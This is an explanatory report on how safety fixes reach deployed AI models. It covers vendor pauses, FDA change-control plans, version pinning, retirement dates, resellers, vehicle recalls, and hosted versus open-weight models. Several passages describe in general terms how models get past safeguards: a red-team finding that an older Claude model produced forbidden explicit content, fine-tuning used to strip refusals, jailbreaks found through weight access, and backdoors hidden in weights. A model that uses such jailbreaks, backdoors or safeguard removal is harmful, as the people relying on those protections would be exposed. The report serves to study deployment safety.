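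The halt clearly kept a model that was worse at respecting limits away from the public. It may also have held back a safety fix, but the case is not evidence of that, because the improvements OpenAI described concerned usefulness. The halt did not stop all new releases. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* notes that OpenAI upgraded the cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference in September.

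On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks and that it had also put off the general release of some existing models. Some press reports merged these two decisions, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports them separately.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the training delay and the release delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the training delay was to give staff time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had triggered it. The releases had to wait for better classifiers against misuse. Amodei wrote that the existing ones "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces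 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

The postponed models may contain improvements that users of the current ones would like, though Anthropic's stated reasons don't establish that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, so existing customers did not lose all updates. The pause could speed up some fixes, because Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and could use a better classifier with its current models too, though whether it will do so is also a matter of inference.

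A halt to training can delay fixes more than a halt to releases can. After a separate incident in September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A pause that broad would delay any fix that needs further training or tests with tools, unless the company makes an exception. Anthropic is trying out a different rule, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop later ones, which includes an exception for safety work. According to Business Today, that work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei also wants regulators to have the power to stop a model's deployment, and such a law would need a similar exception for fixes.

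### Changes approved in advance

In regulated industries, a fix may have to wait for permission as well as tests. In the United States, makers of most medical devices that carry significant risk need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may need it again before a major change. A maker that improves its software every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly.

A predetermined change control plan avoids some of them. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software two years later. The guidance asks for three parts:

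- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for the maker to verify each one
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

Suppose a company sold the painkiller chatbot as a medical device, with a safety classifier that blocks doses above the daily maximum. Its plan could allow retraining the classifier whenever customers phrase questions in new ways. The protocol might require testing on new questions that staff never use for training. The new classifier would have to catch at least 99% of dangerous doses and block no more than 1% of safe answers. The company would release it to 5% of users first and return to the old one if complaints doubled. The assessment would consider risks such as blocking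 a customer who needs an urgent answer.

The table shows how other fixes would probably fare. The plan cannot change what the device is for, and it covers only changes the maker can describe in advance.

| Change to the device | Would it fit a plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistyped dose in the database | Usually needs no plan | It returns the device to what the FDA authorised |
| Retrain the safety classifier on new phrasings | Yes | The maker can fix the method and pass marks beforehand |
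| Fine-tune the model on more dosage questions | Yes, with broad regression tests | The purpose stays the same, but other answers may change |
| Edit the system prompt | Yes, for kinds of edit that the plan describes | Each edit can go through the same tests |
| Move to the vendor's next general-purpose model | Probably not | The maker can't know what the vendor will change |
| Start to recommend prescription drugs | No | The device would have a new purpose |

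A company that builds a device on another company's model therefore needs a pinned version or advance notice from the vendor, because the vendor could otherwise change the model in ways the plan does not cover. A plan also helps little with a type of flaw that nobody foresaw.

The EU AI Act contains a similar provision for high-risk systems. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial if the provider planned them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The FDA approves such plans itself, but under the Act an outside body may not have approved them, because the providers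 of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves.

### Oversight in proportion to the update

Neither arrangement covers most updates to general-purpose models. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, which represents its authors' views and not the OECD's, proposes a rule for these updates. Under this rule, updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms should trigger a full risk assessment, while minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could have a simpler one or none. The proposal is meant to encourage safety updates, and it would have vendors document every change in a standard format and monitor how it affects the model's behaviour.

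This would let a retrained safety classifier reach users faster than a new model, which makes sense, since a heavy assessment would leave users exposed to the original flaw for longer. Deciding which category an update belongs to is difficult, because the vendor knows most about the change and has a reason to call it minor. A release that combines a safety fix with a new feature would presumably need the full assessment, which would give vendors another reason to ship fixes separately.

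The size of an update is also a poor guide to the damage it can do. The file that crashed 8.5 million computers was a routine addition to a security product, and it might have counted as a safety update under a rule like this one. Even the smallest fix therefore needs a basic regression test, a staged release and a way to restore the old version.

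## Getting the fix to every running copy

Suppose the vendor has trained a new version of its model that gives the right painkiller dose and passes every test. If the pharmacy's software still sends requests to the old version, the next customer will still get the wrong dose. A fix protects people only once the software they use switches to the new version, and in most forms of deployment someone other than the vendor has to make that switch.

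### The vendor's own apps

A vendor can deliver a fix most easily in its own apps, where it can update everyone at once. It can also correct smaller problems through the system prompt. For example, Willison (2026) reproduces a system prompt passage in which Anthropic tells Claude about the suspension of Fable 5 in June. The suspension happened after Claude's training data ended, so that passage is Claude's only source of information about it.

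Even here, people can keep using old versions if the vendor lets them choose between models. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to the public because many users and researchers found it especially compelling, so people could still encounter any flaws in its weights.

### How pinning works and why customers want it

Every request to a vendor's API includes a model name, which determines the weights that produce the answer. Some names always refer to the same version, while others are aliases that the vendor can point at a newer one. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest", for example, refers to the newest model that paying ChatGPT users have. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved the alias to a new model on 24 November 2026 and will keep moving it. The *Changelog* recommends the GPT-6.2 models for finished products.

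An alias brings fixes without any work by the deployer, but it may not bring all of them. Google Cloud offers aliases that follow a model's latest stable version. In November 2025, the alias "gemini-2.0-flash" still pointed to a version from February, although Google had released Gemini 2.5 Flash in June. Because the alias followed only Gemini 2.0 versions, a customer who relied on it would have missed any fix that Google made only in Gemini 2.5.

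Customers pin a version because a new one can break something that worked. Microsoft warns Azure customers that an upgrade may change a model's behaviour and affect the products that depend on it. A pharmacy that has checked 500 of its chatbot's dosage answers knows much less about the next version than about the one it tested. An auditor who wants to know why the chatbot gave a certain answer in March also needs the version that was running then.

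The deployer may also need to change its own code. Many developers set a parameter called temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A low setting makes answers more repeatable, which helps with testing. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any request that changes this setting from its default. If a customer moves from Opus 4.6 to one of these models to get a safety fix, every request may fail until a programmer removes the setting.

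Deployers who have fine-tuned a model can lose more when it is retired, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. From 6 January 2027, its customers also can't start new fine-tuning through the self-service platform. If the pharmacy had trained the correct doses into GPT-4.1, it would lose that version on 14 January and have to correct the replacement some other way, perhaps through the system prompt. On Azure, it would have nine more months, because Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 running until October 2027.

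### What can change under a pinned version

Microsoft does not change a model's weights once the model is in general release. It still patches the software that runs the model, but says these security patches do not affect the answers. Pinning a model version does not freeze its safety classifiers, and the vendor can also change usage limits and any system prompt it adds. As described earlier, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers twice in the summer of 2026 under the same model name. A customer who had pinned Fable 5 in June would have seen different refusals in August.

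This gives the vendor a quick way to protect customers who are not ready to switch to the new weights. For example, a classifier that catches doses above the daily maximum could protect the pharmacy's customers while the pharmacy still uses the old weights.

A pinned version is less stable than customers may expect, and they may not notice when it changes. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy a day after launch, when researchers and developers objected. Anyone who used the model on both days used the same named version under different rules. Deployers should therefore retest pinned versions from time to time.

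### Retirement schedules

If the vendor fixes a flaw only in new weights, and no classifier covers it, customers pinned to the old version keep the flaw until they upgrade or the vendor retires that version. The retirement date therefore determines how long customers who never upgrade voluntarily are exposed.

The table gives the general rules from the companies' documentation. Google's rules come from its *Gemini deprecations* page as of June 2026, and Microsoft's are from May. The Bedrock rules come from AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models that joined the service on or after 7 September 2026.

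| Company | Automatic upgrade | Minimum notice of retirement | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only through an alias | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Requests fail, though some customers can pay for dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | None at retirement | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google | Only through an alias | Promised, but with no stated length | Requests fail |
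| Microsoft Azure | Depends on the deployer's settings and type of contract | 60 days; 30 days for previews; less for security or compliance problems | Automatic upgrade, or requests fail |
| Amazon Bedrock | None | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the vendor |

Actual notice periods do not always follow the rule. OpenAI gave customers six months to leave GPT-5, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later. One customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that this was less than the required notice. OpenAI did not explain the shorter period in its announcement. Shorter notice removes old flaws sooner but gives customers less time to test the replacement, and a rushed move can introduce new faults.

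Google gives only the earliest date on which a model might shut down, which makes planning harder. In June 2026, it recommended that customers leaving Gemini 2.5 Pro move to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers who followed this advice might soon have had to move again, because Google had shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro less than four months after releasing it.

Microsoft retires most models 18 months after general release and closes them to new customers after 12. Deployers on standard contracts can set their software to switch to each new default version, to switch only when the current version expires, or never to switch automatically. With the last setting, the product stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default. Customers with reserved capacity always have to switch versions themselves.

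On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and upgraded their standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 under the standard regional contract in the eight affected regions, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another type of deployment. Automatic upgrades increase uptake because they reach even customers who have forgotten about the product. But if a pharmacy uses the model to answer questions about doses and hasn't tested the new version, its customers will be the first to find out how it answers them.

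Anthropic's published rules contain no safety exception to the 60 days. But the company can move much faster in an emergency, as it did when it disabled Fable 5 on the evening of the government's order.

### Cloud resellers

A model that its vendor has retired may still be available on other platforms. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API and to Microsoft's service. On Google Cloud, whichever company manages the model, Anthropic or Google, sets its retirement date. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock. The table compares Anthropic's dates with the latest ones in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models that joined Bedrock before September 2026.

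| Model | Anthropic's retirement date | Last date on Bedrock | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (Canada) | 16 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 (Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore) | Over 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 5 months |
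| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | Over 4 months |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given the wrong painkiller dose, the flaw would have stopped affecting Anthropic's direct customers in October 2025, but it could have continued for another year at a pharmacy in Singapore that used the model through Bedrock.

AWS promises to keep these older models for at least 12 months after launch and to give customers at least six months' notice before removing them. In the second half of the notice period, the vendor may raise the price, which gives slow customers a reason to move. AWS also cuts off new customers when the notice period begins, and existing ones may lose access if they make no requests for 15 days. This removes some forgotten copies, but not those that still get requests. Despite the six-month promise, AWS lists a notice period of only five or six weeks for several old Claude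 models in Asia, Canada and elsewhere.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model on Bedrock, follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the safety exception. This seems better when a flaw is serious, because a single decision by OpenAI then covers Bedrock customers too.

Resellers can also drop a model before its vendor does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 in the company's data service, six weeks before Anthropic's own date. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice but may adjust this to match the vendor's schedule.

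Another company may sit between the reseller or vendor and the user. Make, for example, sells software for building automated workflows, some of which send requests to Claude. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that any workflow using a retired model would fail unless they replaced the model themselves. It recommended Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 4. By December, Anthropic's own list recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead, so customers who had followed Make's advice were two generations behind.

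### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch found that older Claude models still on sale produced content that Anthropic's rules forbid, while newer ones resisted. Ray and Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* reports that Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in response to all ten direct requests. A researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty program and received only automated replies. Opus 4.6 was then handling roughly 1.17 million API requests a day, and customers could also get it through Microsoft and Amazon.

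Ray and Scott write for a design firm and mostly summarise other people's findings, so their figures are second-hand. Ten requests is a small test, but a model that complied with 74% of such requests would comply with all ten only about once in 20 tests (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate was probably higher than 74%. The 1.17 million requests show how widely people used the model, but not how many of those requests were for explicit content.

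Explicit text is much less dangerous than help with a weapon, but it would still matter to a company that had built a children's homework assistant on Opus 4.6 and assumed that Anthropic's usage rules described what the model would do.

In early December, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.6 as active, which it defines as fully supported and recommended for use. It will not retire the model before 5 February 2027, about six months after the findings. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service may have it for longer. AWS had not set an end date, and its rule of six months' notice means that a notice in December would keep the model running until June.

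Anthropic says it currently retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. Retirement dates set for that reason have no particular connection to how serious a model's flaws are, so customers can't assume that a flawed version will be retired sooner than a sound one.

Anthropic could deal with the problem without retiring Opus 4.6. On its own platforms, it could screen the model's answers with a classifier without changing the weights. On Bedrock, where Anthropic has no access to the running copies, AWS would have to install any such change. If deployers knew about the flaw, they could also add their own filter or switch to a newer model.

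### Customers' own servers and isolated servers

When a system runs on a customer's own servers, a fix takes effect only after the customer installs it, and the vendor may not know that the old version is still running.

Microsoft runs a separate cloud for US government agencies, which typically offers only one version of a model at a time. When a new version arrives, both are available for 30 days, so agencies have only a month to test a fix and switch to it. Microsoft also doesn't upgrade agencies automatically if the new version isn't in their region yet, whereas in the commercial cloud it would install the version as part of the upgrade. An agency may therefore have to wait for a fix to reach its region.

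To update a fully isolated server, someone has to copy the new files, check them for tampering, carry them in and install them. Suppose a hospital admits updates to such a system once every three months. A fix released at a random time waits about 45 days on average before anyone inside can begin to test it, and one released the day after an update waits almost three months. A new system prompt or a small classifier is easier to carry in than a full set of weights, so the hospital might reasonably admit prompts and classifiers more often.

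Until a fix arrives, isolation protects against some of the danger, because a stranger on the internet can't send a jailbreak to a server that has no connection. But it doesn't help when a nurse asks an honest question and gets the wrong dose.

### Devices and vehicles

If a phone or a speaker only passes questions to a model on a server, the server's owner can fix the model for everyone. If the model runs on the device, each device has to receive the new version, and an older device may not have enough memory for it. The Android study suggests that device owners would not be the main obstacle to these updates.

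For cars, by contrast, a regulator can demand a fix and track its progress. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), repair the vehicles for free and report at intervals how many it has repaired. These duties apply even when the repair is a software update the owner receives at home.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, and began sending out an update with more warnings and checks within days. Most of the delay came before the recall decision, which took 28 months from the start of NHTSA's investigation in August 2021.

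In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA had opened its inquiry in October. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it did not have to wait for owners, and it had already updated every affected vehicle by mid-November. However, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses illegally after the update.

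Waymo installed the fix on every recalled vehicle within weeks, but the fault still recurred. Judged by NHTSA's repair counts alone, both recalls would look successful, because the counts don't measure how updated vehicles behave on the road. For most AI models, outsiders don't know how many copies have been fixed and have no power to require a fix.

### A procedure for deployers

A deployer can find out which of its own products have a fix, but it can't see how many of the vendor's other customers have it.

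1. **List every model version in use.** The list should include the seller, the region, the person responsible for the product and the retirement date. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by model and access key, which helps to find forgotten products. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS let software look up a model's status automatically. On Azure, "deprecated" in the documentation means that existing customers can still use the model, while the same word in the automatic reply means that Microsoft has switched it off. Anthropic advises customers of cloud platforms to check their dates themselves and not to rely on an email.

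2. **Test the known flaw against each version.** The test should run through the finished product, with its own system prompt, database and filters, because any of these may hide the flaw or cause it. It should include many differently worded questions. The deployer should test the same model separately for each seller, since their classifiers may differ.

3. **Set a deadline for leaving each version.** The deadline has to fall before the retirement date, with enough time to test the replacement and correct what it breaks. A version that fails the test needs an earlier deadline and a temporary restriction, however long the vendor intends to support it. A version that no longer receives updates should also go early, because a flaw that somebody finds next month may never get a fix.

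The table shows what the pharmacy's list might look like in early December 2026. The retirement dates are real and the rest is invented.

| Product | Version and seller | Responsible | Retirement date | Wrong answers to 300 dosage questions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chatbot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Web team | 8 April 2027 | 6 | 20 December 2026 |
| Telephone assistant | GPT-4.1, OpenAI | Call centre | 14 January 2027 | 0 | 7 January 2027 |
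| Staff search tool | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | IT department | Not before 5 February 2027 | 2 | 31 January 2027 |

The website chatbot moves first because it gives customers wrong doses, although it could run for another four months. Until it moves, it sends every dosage question to a pharmacist. The telephone assistant also has to move, even though it gave no wrong answers. The staff search tool can wait until the end of January if the pharmacists who use it know about the fault and check each dose.

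The pharmacy also has to decide what happens if it misses a deadline. Where the seller offers automatic upgrades, the pharmacy can accept an untested version or let the product stop. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, stopping is probably safer, because customers can still telephone the pharmacy. After each move to a new version, somebody should check the usage records to confirm that the old one no longer receives requests.

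## Systems only the vendor can upgrade, compared with open-weight models

If a model has learned a wrong dose, a pharmacy that rents a hosted model has to wait for the vendor to correct the weights, while one that runs an open-weight model can try to correct them the same night but may have to do the work itself. Which arrangement protects people better depends partly on how competent the vendor and the deployer are, and partly on whether the flaw causes accidents or helps people who want to do harm.

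### The case for leaving upgrades to the vendor

A vendor that hosts its model can update it for every customer at once. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, contrasts this with open-weight models, whose developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. A safety fix can therefore protect every user of a hosted model on the day it is released, but may never reach some downloaded copies.

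Hosting also lets the vendor see how people use the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that a company that controls access can check who its customers are, look for misuse and enforce its usage rules. If one customer tries a new jailbreak, the vendor may be able to block it for everyone the next day. The developer of an open-weight model might never learn that the jailbreak exists.

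Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people now download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. If somebody found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a better version and take the old one off the site, but the copies people already had would go on working. (The number of such copies is unknown, since one company may download the same file many times.)

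These advantages are smaller for customers who pin a version, buy through a reseller or run isolated servers. They also depend on the vendor choosing to act. Anthropic, for example, kept Opus 4.6 on sale after outsiders found that it produced forbidden content.

A vendor can also lose control of a closed model if somebody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that a stolen model would carry risks similar to those of an open-weight model, possibly without any of the precautions developers take before an open release. They knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

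### The case for open weights

If the vendor ignores the pharmacist's report, a pharmacy using an open-weight model can correct the model itself. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that methods exist for adding a corrected fact to a model's weights within minutes. As Arif and colleagues observed, such edits are often narrow and brittle. But the maximum daily dose of one painkiller is a narrow fact, so an edit might be enough, provided the pharmacy then tests the model on many wordings of the question and on the doses of other drugs.

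Deployers can also make fixes that a vendor would have little reason to make. Bengio and colleagues mention models that people have adapted to minority languages or to medical note-taking. If a model gives wrong drug doses only when customers ask in Welsh, a large vendor may give the fault low priority, but a Welsh health service would want to fix it first. The health service could also run the model on its own computers and keep patients' data there.

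Researchers outside the company also benefit from open weights. According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what is known about the weaknesses of language models comes from research on open-weight models, and that research has been useful for closed models too. Bengio and colleagues agree that open release makes someone more likely to find a harmful flaw, but add that this is not guaranteed.

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a user who has the hardware to run it. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had no such protection. But an open-weight model becomes outdated, and a user who can't train a replacement depends on some developer for the next one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so for many products the loss of quality from switching to an open-weight model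 would be tolerable.

The weak point in this case is that most deployers lack the necessary competence. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a closed model may be better for people with little technical expertise, who are unlikely to host or modify a model anyway. They consider open weights better for users who want to host and modify a model and will add their own safeguards.

A deployer can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can install a fix for all its customers at once, much as the vendor of a closed model can. If the host is slow, the deployer can move to another host that offers the same model. For a pharmacy without engineers, this may be the best way to avoid depending on a single company, although it doesn't stop people who run their own copies to misuse them.

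### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can withdraw every copy. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or keep one on a disk. Products already built on the model also keep its flaws until their makers replace it.

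The developer can't add protection afterwards either. It could publish a safety classifier for the model, but anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but users can remove them by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

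A corrected release has no effect on these copies. It can still prevent accidents, because honest deployers want a model that works and many will install the new release.

Openness can also help attackers directly. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers who could see a model's weights found more effective jailbreaks than those who could only send it requests. Some of these jailbreaks also worked on other models. A flaw found using open weights may therefore also affect closed models, though their vendors can block it on their own servers.

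### Where the comparison with open-source software fails

Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, argue that if enough people review the code, somebody will notice every bug. Many people make the same argument for open AI models. The developers of the most open models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, publish the training data and the training process along with the weights. Zingg and colleagues tested the argument against these models and found that the comparison with software fails at almost every step of a fix.

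A programmer repairing open-source software starts by finding the faulty lines of code. A model's weights have no such lines, and the published training data is too large for people or automated tools to examine in enough depth.

A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting a few lines of code. Someone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it or use "unlearning", which is training meant to remove something the model knows. Both methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the only way to be certain is to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do after every discovery. Even retraining can't guarantee safe answers, because a model can produce harmful text that was never in its training data. So although anyone can change a local copy of an open-weight model, few people can correct it reliably.

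Other people will want to check a repaired model before they use it. With software, a reproducible build lets them compile the published code themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program on offer. Training does not allow this comparison, because training twice on the same data with the same process produces different weights. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. Outsiders therefore have no practical way to confirm that a large model's weights came from the data its developer published.

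A model offered as a safety fix could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase sets off. Users can protect themselves against impostors by comparing the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the real developer publishes. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file, but not that the developer was honest. Researchers have made training verifiable for a model with about one billion parameters, but the method does not yet work for leading models.

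The finished fix then has to reach users. App stores, package managers (programs that install and update other programs) and automatic updaters deliver software fixes, but open-weight models have no established equivalent. The owner of a copy that runs offline may not hear that a new version exists. If a deployer has fine-tuned the old version, the fix may not work on the changed weights or may break the product.

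Finally, users have to want the fix. People install security patches for ordinary software because an unpatched program endangers their own computers, and each installation leaves attackers with fewer targets. But if a jailbroken model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the victims are other people. The person who wants the weapon has no reason to install the fix, and the victims are no safer if honest users install it.

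This last argument is convincing for deliberate misuse but does not apply to the painkiller case. The pharmacy has a strong interest in installing a correct dose, because a wrong one harms its own customers.

Some of the other problems are at least as bad for closed models. Their vendors can't find a faulty line in the weights either, and outsiders can check even less. Zingg and colleagues also cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of security flaws, so openness may never have protected software as well as its supporters claim.

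The lack of update notices looks like the easiest of these problems to solve. A download site could offer to email everyone who downloaded a flawed version. This would help careful deployers but would not reach people who got their copy from somebody else.

Zingg and colleagues stress that their conclusions depend on current tools. One such tool is attested training, in which protected hardware signs a record of the code and data used to train a model. So far it works only for small models and for fine-tuning. If it became practical for large models, users could check a fix without trusting its developer, although they would have to trust the hardware maker.

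### Prevention before release

If no fix can reach every copy, a developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by removing text about biology that could be relevant to weapons before training. They used a public test with fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for the dangerous material. (This O'Brien is not the one who wrote *Deployment corrections*.)

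Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

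They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the questions about dangerous biology, but roughly as well on general knowledge.

In the more important test, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 training steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge. A pharmacy that fine-tuned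 a filtered model on its own leaflets would therefore be less likely to remove the protection by accident.

An attacker could go further than the researchers did. Their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which is cheap, and they do not consider 300 million tokens a large amount. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The collection they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

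Filtering also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without fine-tuning. Filtered models answered well when a passage containing the answer was placed before the question. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. How much this matters depends on the information. A model adds little by repeating a passage that an attacker can find with a search engine, but it might add more by connecting several passages.

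Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering made no difference to gpt-oss. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It's also unclear how filtering could separate the good and bad uses of the same skills, such as defending and attacking computer networks. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weren't trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to leading models. Even so, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

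Filtering works only against dangers the developer foresees. It would not have prevented the wrong painkiller dose unless somebody had spotted the faulty documents beforehand. It can also remove information a deployer needs. If a developer filtered out toxicology, the pharmacy's chatbot might have no information about overdoses. The pharmacy could then supply a page on overdoses with each question, since filtered models can still use information in the prompt.

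Developers have two other ways to reduce the risk before they publish weights. They can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it becomes. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the modified versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Developers can also offer the model only as a hosted system for the first months, while the release is still reversible. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans.

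### Depending on one developer

When many products use the same model, whether open-weight or closed, a flaw in it affects all of them at once. Users of a closed model must also all wait for one company to fix the weights, and that company can change or withdraw the model for its own reasons.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how a large customer may come to see a vendor's control over an AI system as a threat. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Anthropic agreed to drop its usage restrictions except those on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's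 technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to serve the department for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. Part of the argument was about who could change a model after delivery. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the government believed Anthropic could keep hidden, or backdoor, access to models installed in national security systems. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California found that Anthropic had no such access and that there was no basis for believing it would sabotage its model. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism.

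On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to prevent work the department considered authorised under its contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

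The two rulings are compatible partly because a vendor can change a customer's system in more than one way. Some vendors can change a copy that is already running, but Lin found that Anthropic could not. A vendor can also build the change into the next version, and the appeals court's concern about Claude's design seems to fit this second method better.

Any customer who wants safety fixes is exposed to the second kind of change. The department could keep an old copy that nobody outside can alter, but that copy would keep its old flaws. To remove a flaw from the weights, the department would have to install new weights from Anthropic, and it could look for other changes only by testing the model, because it could not read the weights. With an open-weight model, the department could remove restrictions itself, but it would still have to trust that whoever trained the model had not hidden a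 backdoor in it.

A vendor may also do nothing, as xAI may have done after it sent an automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak. If the pharmacy's vendor does nothing, the pharmacy can block dosage questions or switch to another model. The owner of a device with a built-in model may have neither option, because the maker often controls which software the device accepts. If the vendor goes out of business, a hosted model stops working when its servers shut down, unless another company takes it over. A licensed copy on a customer's own servers might keep running, but nobody would be left to correct its weights.

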